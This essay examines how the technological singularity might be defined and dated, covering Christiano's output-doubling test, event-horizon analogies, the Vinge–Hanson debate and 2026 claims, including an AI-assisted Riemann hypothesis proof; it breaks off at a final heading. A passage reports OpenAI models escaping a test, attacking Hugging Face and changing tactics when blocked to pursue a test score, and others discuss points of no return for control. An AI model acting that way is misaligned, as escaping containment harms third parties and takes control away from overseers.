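"Gradual" is as vague as "singularity", but in 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a precise test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes his test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The same should hold at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

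Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in eight years if it grows about 9%. At 3% a year, which Christiano treats as normal, doubling takes 23 years. The table follows three imaginary worlds where output is set at 100 in 2030 and grew 3% a year before that.

| Year | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2031 | 110 | 110 | 103 |
| 2032 | 130 | 126 | 106 |
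| 2033 | 160 | 152 | 109 |
| 2034 | 205 | 190 | 113 |
| 2035 | 420 | 400 | 240 |
| Result | Slow | Fast | Fast |

In all three worlds, output first doubles within a year between 2034 and 2035. World A had already doubled its output in the previous four years, so it passes the test for a slow takeoff. World C had grown by only 13%, so it clearly fails. World B also fails because it had grown by 90%, just short of doubling, although its economy had been growing at about 17% a year and life there would have felt much more like life in A than in C.

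The test sets a sharp cutoff for the vague word "gradual", so cases close to the cutoff look alike. But an economist can check the result without deciding what intelligence is or whether the singularity has begun, and two people who disagree about "gradual" can bet on it.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build and almost as useful. Before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, people should therefore have a merely very powerful one that is already transforming the economy. A singularity that is "slow" in his sense need not be far off, and *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the word as misleading for this reason. A smooth transition might take less time than an abrupt one, because useful early systems help people build the later ones.

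### What counts as fast

AI Impacts applied the test to estimates of world output that begin long before farming. It found only two apparent cases of a fast takeoff. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around when people took up farming, though it had apparently never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. The records for the earlier case are sparse.

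This test compares a period of growth with the growth that came before it, so "fast" means abrupt. By this test the Industrial Revolution was slow, and the change that came with farming was fast even though it lasted six thousand years. A takeoff that fails the one-year version must include at least one year of extraordinary growth, but the test does not identify a day within that year.

Measuring the transition by economic output can make steady progress in AI look sudden. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve smoothly for years while it was too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Once it became a large part, output would leap.

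A reply to that post, apparently from Christiano, works out when this would happen. Suppose that AI can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 100, since the total then rises from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was only about 1, so the total grew from about 101 to 200 over those four years. This is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

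If AI's output grew fivefold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced about a third as much as people. With human output growing at 3% a year, the total would have risen by only about 50% in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. The takeoff counts as fast whenever AI's output multiplies by more than about 3.2 each year, but that output follows a smooth curve whether the takeoff is fast or slow.

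The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from an earlier 30%, but nearly all of that probability is for worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff, like World B. It gives less than 10% to a sudden leap from an ordinary world. So even if the world fails Christiano's test, the transition may still take several years of upheaval, with no obvious date for historians to assign to the singularity.

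### An economy that gives no warning

Yudkowsky thinks the test is wrong to rely on world output. In his main scenario, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence appears, and then "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". World output would give no warning, because regulation and habit keep it on trend until something is powerful enough to ignore them.

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a slightly worse AI must have nearly as great an effect. Chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain, he argues, but they do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make each AI system useful, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still produced a very general intelligence through fairly small changes to an ape. He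 concludes that such a step exists, and that engineers might come across it before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy.

The two of them can agree that some earlier system will always come close to the decisive one. As Yudkowsky says of the Chicago reactor, an almost-critical pile existed an hour before the critical one. But they disagree about how much the earlier system can do.

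### The record to late 2026

Christiano's test had not produced a result by late 2026, because world output had not doubled within four years, let alone within one. Measures of AI itself provide more evidence. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests measuring a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. By that standard, jumps are extremely rare across technologies, and AI Impacts had not seen a convincing reason to expect one around AGI, though it treats the question as open.

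The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used, can be read this way. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* put the best score at 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The score rose by about 9 points a year until December 2024 and by about 14 a year after that. At the later rate, the 17 points gained in the last thirteen months amount to about fourteen months of progress, so the score has not jumped, although it began to rise faster in 2024.

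Such an index can hide a jump in a single ability. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go, but an average over many tests would have shown much less of a break. More importantly, people were still doing part of the research throughout this period, and the case for a hard takeoff concerns what happens after they stop. In the Chicago reactor, too, the neutron count levelled off after every movement of the control rod except the last. Smooth progress so far is good evidence against predictions of a leap from today's methods by 2026, but only weak evidence about how research would progress once AI could sustain it without people.

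Revenue shows AI's place in the economy more directly. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), put it close to $70 billion, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If that figure is right, revenue has roughly tripled each year, as in the worked example.

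Seventy billion dollars is only about 0.07% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Revenue is not the same as output, and one company is not the whole industry, but the figure can serve as a starting point. If AI's output began at that level and tripled every year, it would first add as much to the world economy as ordinary 3% growth does in the fourth year. The first one-year doubling of the world economy would begin less than three years after that, and the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test.

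## A horizon that cannot be seen from inside

Even a slow takeoff could pass a point of no return on a single day, and people might carry on as usual, unaware that they could no longer turn back. Nick Bostrom suggested something like this to Business Insider, according to The Week, when he compared entering the singularity to falling into a black hole. The person falling will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and is then cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet to her "everything still seems the same as before".

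On this view the boundary is sharp, but nobody notices crossing it. Epistemicists also believe in sharp lines that nobody can find, but they struggle to explain why a line falls where it does. The location of a black hole's horizon is simple to explain, because the horizon encloses the region from which light can never escape.

### Falling into a large black hole

Writers on technology often confuse the horizon with the singularity, and Science 2.0's *Singularity* notes that the same confusion occurred early in the history of black hole physics. The horizon is only a surface in empty space around the singularity. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* confuses the two when it says that nobody can observe anything past the point where space-time breaks down. The limit on observation is the horizon, which can be very far from that point.

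The black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 has a mass of about 6.5 billion suns. Its horizon is about 19 billion kilometres from its centre, roughly four times Neptune's distance from the Sun. A traveller who fell in could take up to 28 hours to get from the horizon to the singularity.

She would feel nothing as she crossed because she would be in free fall and therefore weightless. The danger comes from the difference in gravity's pull between her feet and her head. At the horizon of a black hole of ten solar masses, this difference is about 20 million times the Earth's gravity, and she would be killed before she reached it. But the difference at the horizon shrinks with the square of the black hole's mass, so at M87 it is far too small to feel. Bostrom's comparison therefore needs a large black hole.

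In Einstein's theory of gravity, which Bostrom's description follows, the traveller would notice nothing special at the horizon. The formula that physicists first used for black holes contains a term that becomes infinite there, and for decades this made the horizon look like a place where something extreme happens. But the infinity comes only from the choice of coordinates, much as all lines of longitude meet at the North Pole even though the ice there is ordinary. Some physicists have argued since 2012 that quantum effects would put intense radiation at the horizon, which the traveller would notice.

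Friends watching from a safe distance could not time the crossing either, because they would see her slow down, redden and fade, but never go through. Still, a boundary that nobody can feel can sometimes be located. If she had worked out the mass of the black hole and her own path before she fell, she could tell from her watch roughly when she was crossing.

### A boundary that depends on what comes later

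Her calculation assumes that nothing else will fall into the black hole. If more matter is on its way, the horizon is already farther out than she thinks, and she may have crossed it earlier.

In an extreme example, a woman floats in empty space at the centre of a huge, thin shell of light that is closing in from every direction. The shell carries as much energy as M87's black hole, so it will form a black hole of the same size once its radius has shrunk to 19 billion kilometres. Light takes about 18 hours to travel that far. A radio signal she sends more than 18 hours before the shell shrinks to that size will pass through the shell in time and escape, but any signal she sends later will never get out.

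She is therefore inside the horizon from that moment on, although the shell is still far away and the space around her is ordinary. No warning can reach her before the shell does, because nothing travels faster than light. The shell reaches her 18 hours after it has shrunk to the critical size. By then she has been inside the horizon for 36 hours, and nothing has happened to her until that point.

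Whether she is trapped at noon on Monday depends on what arrives on Tuesday night. If no shell had been coming, she would have been floating in the same empty space at noon but free to leave. "Trapped" describes her future, so it can be true of her on Monday without Tuesday's events changing anything about Monday. In the same way, a lunch can be two friends' last meeting although nothing about the lunch makes it so. Locating an event horizon exactly would require knowing everything that will ever fall in.

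Finding an event horizon requires knowing the whole future, so physicists who simulate colliding black holes often use the apparent horizon instead, which they can find from conditions at a single moment. Roughly, it is where gravity is already strong enough that even light aimed outwards fails to spread out. It gives no warning in the example, because the woman is already trapped while the shell is far away and there is no apparent horizon anywhere near her.

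### Turning back from a technology

A technological point of no return could share the black hole's first feature, the gap between the horizon and the singularity. Suppose that in 2035 so many copies of a capable AI system are running in so many countries that no government could ever recall them all, and that these systems transform the world in 2050. The point of no return would be in 2035 and the transformation in 2050. Bostrom's comparison is about the earlier date, but many people who ask when the singularity will happen want to know the later one.

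The singularity could also resemble a horizon in that people would not notice crossing it. On the morning after the decisive copy started running, shops would open and trains would run as usual.

But a black hole's horizon is the same for every traveller, because nothing can go faster than light. A technological point of no return is more like the one above a waterfall, where the current becomes faster than a rower can row. He might drift past it without noticing, because the water there may be smooth. Yet a stronger rower could turn back from farther down, and someone with a motor from farther still. The location of the point of no return depends on who is trying to return and how hard they try.

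Gary Marcus thinks that people can still switch AI off, and says in The Week's article that it is "mainly because of greed that we don't". If he is right and the greed never weakens, people will always be able to turn back but never do so. Whether they have passed the point of no return then depends on how it is defined. They haven't if it means losing the ability to turn back, but they could have passed it years ago if it means only that they never will. This ambiguity doesn't arise for the traveller in the black hole, who cannot get out however much she wants to.

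It is also unclear whether people would want to return to a world without advanced AI, one in which they can still overrule the machines, or merely one in which progress is slower. The last chance for each could come in a different decade.

In Einstein's theory, a flash of light either will escape a black hole or won't, but regaining control of AI may be a matter of chance. Suppose that people who tried to regain control would have a 90% chance of succeeding in 2030, 50% in 2035 and 5% in 2040. None of these years is the obvious point of no return. Someone could choose the day the chance falls below 1%, but that would be another chosen threshold, like Kurzweil's factor of a billion. So the comparison with a black hole shows how a boundary could be both sharp and impossible to notice, but not that history contains one.

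The black hole's third feature, its dependence on the future, applies almost completely to the singularity. If machines take charge in 2035 and people regain control in 2070, 2035 was not the point of no return, even if everyone alive in 2060 was sure it was. Historians dating the crossing afterwards would have the same trouble, because a later recovery could always prove them wrong.

### The wall and the fog

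Many writers instead use the horizon to mean the limit of what people can foresee. Eden compares the discontinuity in his definition to an event horizon because nobody outside a black hole can see in.

The comparison to a horizon is weaker than it seems, because people can never look into the future and report back. Nobody in 2020 could read a history of 2040, and the same is true of any earlier and later date. The singularity would be a special horizon only if people lost their usual ability to make good guesses about the future.

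In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a version of his essay for the NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) suggested that science fiction writers were the first to feel this loss. They try to work out in detail what technology may do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire within one solar system seemed to lie beyond the wall.

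Five years later, Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. His own comment disputed that there is such a wall. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds. He added that groups of people understand things that no single member does. He saw "no sharp horizon", only vision that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

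Two other commentators named things that people could still predict. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. In 1996, for example, people could give a very high probability to Bill Clinton beating Bob Dole. He added that even a dominant AI would have to obey known physical laws, so it almost certainly could not send signals faster than light. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. His later comparison with a black hole is consistent with this, since it is about being unable to go back rather than unable to see ahead.

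In the online discussion that followed, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) used a comparison like Vinge's but drew a milder conclusion. He reasoned that ants can predict some of what humans do, so people might predict some of what far greater minds do, at least where the behaviour is simple enough for people to grasp.

Vinge told Hanson that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message Hanson forwarded to the discussion list for him, Vinge (1998) restated his point, claiming that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

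The claim that the future becomes "less understandable" is easier to defend than the claim that it lies behind a wall, but it makes the singularity harder to date. A driver in thickening fog can say that she saw clearly at one village and hardly at all at the next, but not exactly where the fog began. Weather services count fog as beginning when visibility falls below a kilometre, a threshold they chose. Understandability also varies by degree, and nobody has proposed a unit for it.

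Vinge could reply that "qualitatively" means a difference in kind, which the first superhuman mind might bring on the day it starts work. That day would then be the boundary. But people would be dating the mind's arrival, and they would need to know which machine counted as superhuman. The resulting loss of understanding might take years to show.

### Chislenko's moving horizon

In a comment reprinted by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, did not expect development to break suddenly from the past at a single point. He preferred the name "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and "an ever-elusive position".

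Chislenko's horizon is much more like the one at sea than the one around a black hole. A swimmer whose eyes are just above the water sees only a few hundred metres, while a sailor thirty metres up a mast sees about twenty kilometres. Each has a different horizon, which moves when they move, so neither can ever cross it. If the singularity is a horizon of this kind, nobody will ever be able to say that they have passed it, and it has no date.

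The horizon can still come closer. If people could once foresee their working lives twenty years ahead and can now foresee only two, surveys could measure the change. One could then define the singularity as the time when foresight shrinks to a year, or a week, but the date would depend on whose foresight the surveys measured. A nurse may have a fair idea of what her job will be like in ten years, while a programmer may be unable to see past next spring. A researcher at an AI company may know about new models months before the programmer does.

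Chislenko thought that for most people the point had already arrived by 1998, because they had no useful model of how civilisation was developing and faster change would confuse them about as much. He expected research organisations to keep understanding the system after unaided individuals no longer could. Damien Sullivan, who also commented on Vinge's essay, thought the singularity was largely a matter of perspective. He could imagine badly educated students having a singularity already, but he found it a bold and implausible claim that even the people who cause the changes and eagerly follow them would be unable to keep up.

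Counting only the best-informed observer would reduce these many horizons to one, but with odd results. The singularity would then come when the last person who could still follow events lost track of them. Almost everyone else could have lost track thirty years earlier, and one engineer who still kept up could delay the singularity. If machines count as observers, it might never come, since they might understand one another.

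The rule would also need to list the subjects it covers, since forecasts of some things may fail long before forecasts of others. None of the 1998 arguments for Vinge's wall shows that all forecasts would fail at the same time.

### Evidence of a crossing that nobody feels

Unlike Bostrom's traveller, who notices nothing, a person whose forecasts keep failing can notice the failures, especially if she wrote the forecasts down. The idea that the singularity is a loss of foresight therefore doesn't fit with the idea that nobody could tell when it happened.

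If the singularity is like an event horizon that can be crossed without noticing, life could still seem normal after it has begun. But the comparison is not evidence that it has begun. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the world has crossed the line, and that an ordinary Monday is equally likely either way. After an ordinary Monday, she should still think the chance is 10%. Sam Altman's claim that we are "past the event horizon", which Kahn (2025) thought might be right, therefore needs other support. A feeling that the present is a turning point doesn't provide it, since, as Anil Seth told Live Science, people would have that feeling anywhere on an exponential curve.

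Vinge listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs, bringing the technological unemployment that people had long predicted, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner, as he thought they already were. In the mid-1960s, a new idea could take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. In 1998 he added another sign, software best described in biological terms. People could tell from such signs that the singularity was getting closer, as the rower can tell from the roar that he is nearing the waterfall, but not whether they had already passed the point where they could have turned back.

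A rower carried downstream can test whether he has passed the point of no return by trying to row back upstream. If he reaches the bank, he had not passed it. If he fails, he knows only that he was not strong enough that day. A government could run a similar test by ordering companies to switch off their most capable systems for a month. If the companies obeyed, the systems stayed off, and hospitals and banks kept working, it would be hard to argue that people had already lost the power to turn back. A failed attempt would show less, since a better-prepared one might succeed.

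The technology executive Robert Szczerba, whom The Week also quotes, proposes a practical test of this kind. He wants business owners to know what their systems can do without supervision, and what evidence would show autonomy growing faster than their controls. He sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. His test resembles the apparent horizon because people can apply it without knowing the future. It has the same weakness, because controls could work on every system today even if a laboratory were about to build one that nobody could stop.

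Telling the Future asks whether we are reaching the point of no return, and mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took problematic steps. These incidents are evidence that the models are hard to control, but whether they are evidence of a point of no return depends on what happened next. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and its developers shut it down an hour later, they have shown that they could still reverse that particular escape.

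The traveller could time her crossing because she had a theory of gravity and had measured the black hole's mass. An observer of AI would likewise need a theory of which measurable quantity makes the change irreversible, and at what value. Bostrom seems to rely on a rough version of one when he says that AI shows only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement and cannot yet keep learning as it works. The models of a self-sustaining research loop are more exact, but published estimates fall on both sides of their threshold, and people might still be able to stop such a loop. Astronomers have tested Einstein's theory on planets, stars and light from distant galaxies. Nobody has seen another civilisation go through a singularity, so theorists could test their account only on the same history in which they were trying to date their own.

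## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In June 2025, Altman claimed in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started, but he gave no date for the crossing. He wrote that the singularity would come bit by bit, with people getting used to each marvel before the next arrived.

He was also careful about what had started. Shivam quotes him describing a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which "isn't the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code". "Larval" could mean that self-improvement had begun or that the real thing was still to come, so readers could take the essay as an announcement or as a forecast. Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory.

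Thirteen months later, Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," without his earlier comparison to a larva. A black hole's horizon is not its singularity, so his statements about the two, taken literally, would give dates about a year apart. He probably didn't mean them that exactly. In the Chinese version of the interview in 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026), he says that this is the moment, but also that everything is growing exponentially and no single moment feels like the tipping point.

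Fortune (2026) contrasts Altman's view with Kurzweil's, in which machines overtake humanity in an unmistakable break. Altman thinks the transformation can begin while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. He could therefore treat each new AI capability as another sign that it has begun, but it is less clear what he would accept as a sign that it has not.

### Who said it when

Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said on 23 March 2026 that he believed AI had effectively reached AGI. He did not conclude that the singularity had come, and The Week reports that he later dismissed talk of it as "made up". Hassabis made his remark about the foothills on 20 May, after Google's developer conference, and described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July, and Altman's podcast followed on 25 July. Stripe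 chose 1 January as its starting date, which is earlier than all of these statements.

Reports disagree about whether Musk's post preceded Altman's remark. The Week puts the post a few weeks earlier, while Shivam writes that Musk endorsed Altman's framing at around the same time. But Shivam's article also reproduces the post, dated 22 July, and 新智元 counts three days between the two, so the post came first by days rather than weeks. The Week may be referring to another post, since Marcus traces versions of Musk's claim to January 2026, to the year before, and as far back as 2017.

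### What the announcements pointed to

Musk was responding to a list of recent events that another user had drawn up. According to 新智元, it included these:

- In April, AI helped to make progress on a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers, and Anthropic announced that its Project Glasswing had found a large number of unknown security flaws in software.
- In May, an internal OpenAI model overturned an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
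- In July, a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another.
- In the same week, news came out that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

The mathematical results suggest that machines can outthink people in at least one field, while the attack suggests that people cannot always contain them. These are different criteria, and an event can support one without bearing on the other, since a model can disprove a conjecture while under its operators' control, or escape without being more intelligent than the people who tried to contain it.

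Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions in the attack over several days, and the models changed tactics whenever something blocked them. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence told *Fortune* that the model was still pursuing the test score it had been told to maximise. Crowcroft blamed poor network security. He told Live Science that OpenAI had not sealed off its test properly, whereas he and his colleagues had built a system that let people work safely on confidential health data behind two firewalls.

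None of the events on the list shows AI improving AI, which Good's argument requires. Shivam reports an Anthropic experiment that comes closer. A team of Claude agents worked on an open research problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said that its models' judgement in choosing goals still lagged far behind.

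Shivam also cites the pace of releases. Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's next leading model followed 186 days later, and the one after that needed only another 73. But companies decide what to call a new model and when to sell it, so shorter gaps may only mean that they now release smaller improvements.

### What the critics required

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he did not think the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman thought so either. He cited Altman's recent forecast that AI would do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That forecast is inconsistent with believing the singularity has begun if the word means that AI does the research. If Altman means something looser, he can believe both, and he and Russell may agree on all the facts.

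The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". This is a fair reply to anyone who offers a list of breakthroughs as proof, though it leaves open what would count as proof. The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, similarly expected AI in a genuine singularity to set its own goals and sustain itself.

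Good's argument doesn't require the machine to want anything. A machine that designed a better one because somebody asked it to would still start the intelligence explosion. By Agrawal's criterion, however, machines could do all the world's research on instruction for a century without a singularity occurring.

Of the people Shivam quotes from Business Insider, only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed with Altman. He said the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the same attack. If a dog slips its lead and runs loose for three days, its owner has lost control of it, but few people would say that dogs are now beyond human control. Barrat and Marcus disagree about how much control must be lost before AI counts as having slipped from our control, and this is the closest the July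 dispute comes to a disagreement over a borderline case.

Marcus also offers the most exact test, a list of ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. By his count in July, AI could do at most two of them, and anyone who disagrees can dispute particular items. He doesn't expect the list to produce a date, however, because AI may advance quickly in some respects and slowly in others. He doubts that there will be "a single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity, and he thinks Hassabis's "foothills" is the safer claim.

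In their University of Sydney article, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter say that "singularity" has a precise meaning. They take from Vinge a two-part definition, in which machines exceed human intelligence and begin a runaway improvement of themselves. But The Week also quotes them as saying that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right that there is no single scale, no point on it can mark where a machine passes a person, and the first part of their definition has no exact meaning. They could still rely on the second part, because whether a system is improving itself doesn't depend on such a scale.

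| Speaker | Has it begun? | Criterion, stated or implied | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | The changes that people once only talked about are happening, even if life feels normal | The criterion |
| Musk, in July | Yes | AI breaks earlier limits in mathematics and security | The criterion |
| Hassabis | Almost, or only just | Nearness to the main event | A borderline case, unless he only meant "soon" |
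| Russell | No | AI does the research that improves AI | The criterion, since he thinks Altman accepts the facts |
| Yampolskiy | No | Something more than rapid progress | The criterion |
| Agrawal | No | Machines have purposes of their own | The criterion |
| Barrat | Yes | People have lost control | How much loss counts, a borderline case |
| Marcus | No | Several, including ten expert tasks | The facts, once a definition is fixed |
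| Riemer and Peter | No | Machines pass people and improve themselves | The criterion, and whether "pass" makes sense |
| Bostrom | Only "first stirrings" | Self-improvement, including learning on the job | A borderline case |

Most of the entries in the last column concern the criterion, so the July dispute is poor evidence that the singularity has a vague boundary. Barrat and Marcus are exceptions, and so are the two South African experts in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026), who agree on the test but not on the verdict. They must disagree either about the facts or about whether the facts are enough to meet the test.

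### A proof that people could check

On Friday 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject.

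According to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*, an early draft of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anthropic had made its stock market debut the day before, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible" because people might suspect a stunt. But people can use a computer to check a Lean proof without trusting its author, which they can't do with an announcement that the singularity has begun.

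The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

1. The statement in the library really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted it before the proof existed.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it without errors.
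3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one that resembles it. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, though not the most general one. For the proof to be wrong, all the checking programs would need to have missed the same mistake, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out.

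Even after this, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. So even this result has several dates. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, he released the proof on the 20th, the Lean community certified it on the 21st, and the institute could not recognise it before late 2028. Each date is exact, but the answer to when AI helped to prove the hypothesis depends on which of these events is meant.

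The checks also don't establish how much of the proof was Claude's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the letter in which Alpöge says that he set the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

### The other results of the autumn

Other announcements appeared around the same time, and by the end of November people had checked them to very different degrees. *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) and *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describe the main ones. One concerns VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems that were conjectured in 1979 to be different. This conjecture is related to the better-known question of whether P equals NP. Another concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures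 how quickly the work of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, grows as they get larger.

| Result | When | State of checking by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, by Alpöge with Claude | 20 November | Several independent programs accept the proof, but mathematicians are still working to understand it |
| VP differs from VNP, in rival proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI | 23 November | Both companies released proofs checked in Lean, but only AI readers had judged whether Anthropic's code states the right theorem |
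| Matrix multiplication exponent of at most 9/4, by OpenAI | October | Independent mathematicians had written up the argument and extended it |
| A step towards defining the Standard Model of physics on a grid, with GPT-6 Astra | 15 November | Partly formalised in Lean; the physicist involved calls it an answer "in principle" more than in practice |
| A quantum theory of gravity without matter, with GPT-6 Astra | 25 November | Unverified, and physicists dispute it |
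| Six papers by Google's Cogentic agents, including one on factoring | Autumn | No outside expert had checked any of them |

The second row shows the limit of a machine check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had already settled that the statement was the right one. The physics is even weaker evidence, because a theory of gravity can be free of logical errors and still be false.

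### Superintelligence by way of one theorem

On 22 November Musk wrote: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, and he didn't say which system he meant. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice.

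Proving one theorem, however hard, does not meet Bostrom's standard of "practically every field". LeCun's example of driving doesn't settle the matter either, because Good required superiority in *intellectual* activities, and it is debatable whether driving is one. Someone could accept everything both men said about the machines and still not know whether to call them superintelligent.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a more careful argument on the same day. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying the proof marks "the beginning of a significant change". He argued that proving the hypothesis was harder than anything people do in nearly any other field, so a "lack of raw intelligence" cannot be holding AI back elsewhere. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that AI would soon automate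 its own improvement, which places the decisive step in the future.

Wang's reasoning assumes, as Riemer and Peter do not, that all intellectual work can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, so that a machine able to do the hardest work can do everything easier. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Experience so far supports this second view, since computers beat the world chess champion long before they could hold a conversation. But Wang has at least made a prediction that can be tested. If AI research still has to wait for people in a few years, he was wrong about what the proof implied.

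Yudkowsky treated the proof as a warning of approaching danger, but he did not say that the singularity had begun. He said that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the sign of dangerously capable AI, and he compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, well short of weapons grade. Because people chose this sign beforehand, nobody can accuse them of picking an impressive result after the fact.

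The proof is better evidence for those who define the singularity by a loss of foresight. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 shortly before the announcement, though he cautions that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date. Within a week of the news, the odds in a betting market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. A swing of that size suggests that the bettors had little idea what to expect in mathematics, but it isn't evidence about whether they could still predict other things, such as house prices.

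### "Not yet", "already entering" and "crossed"

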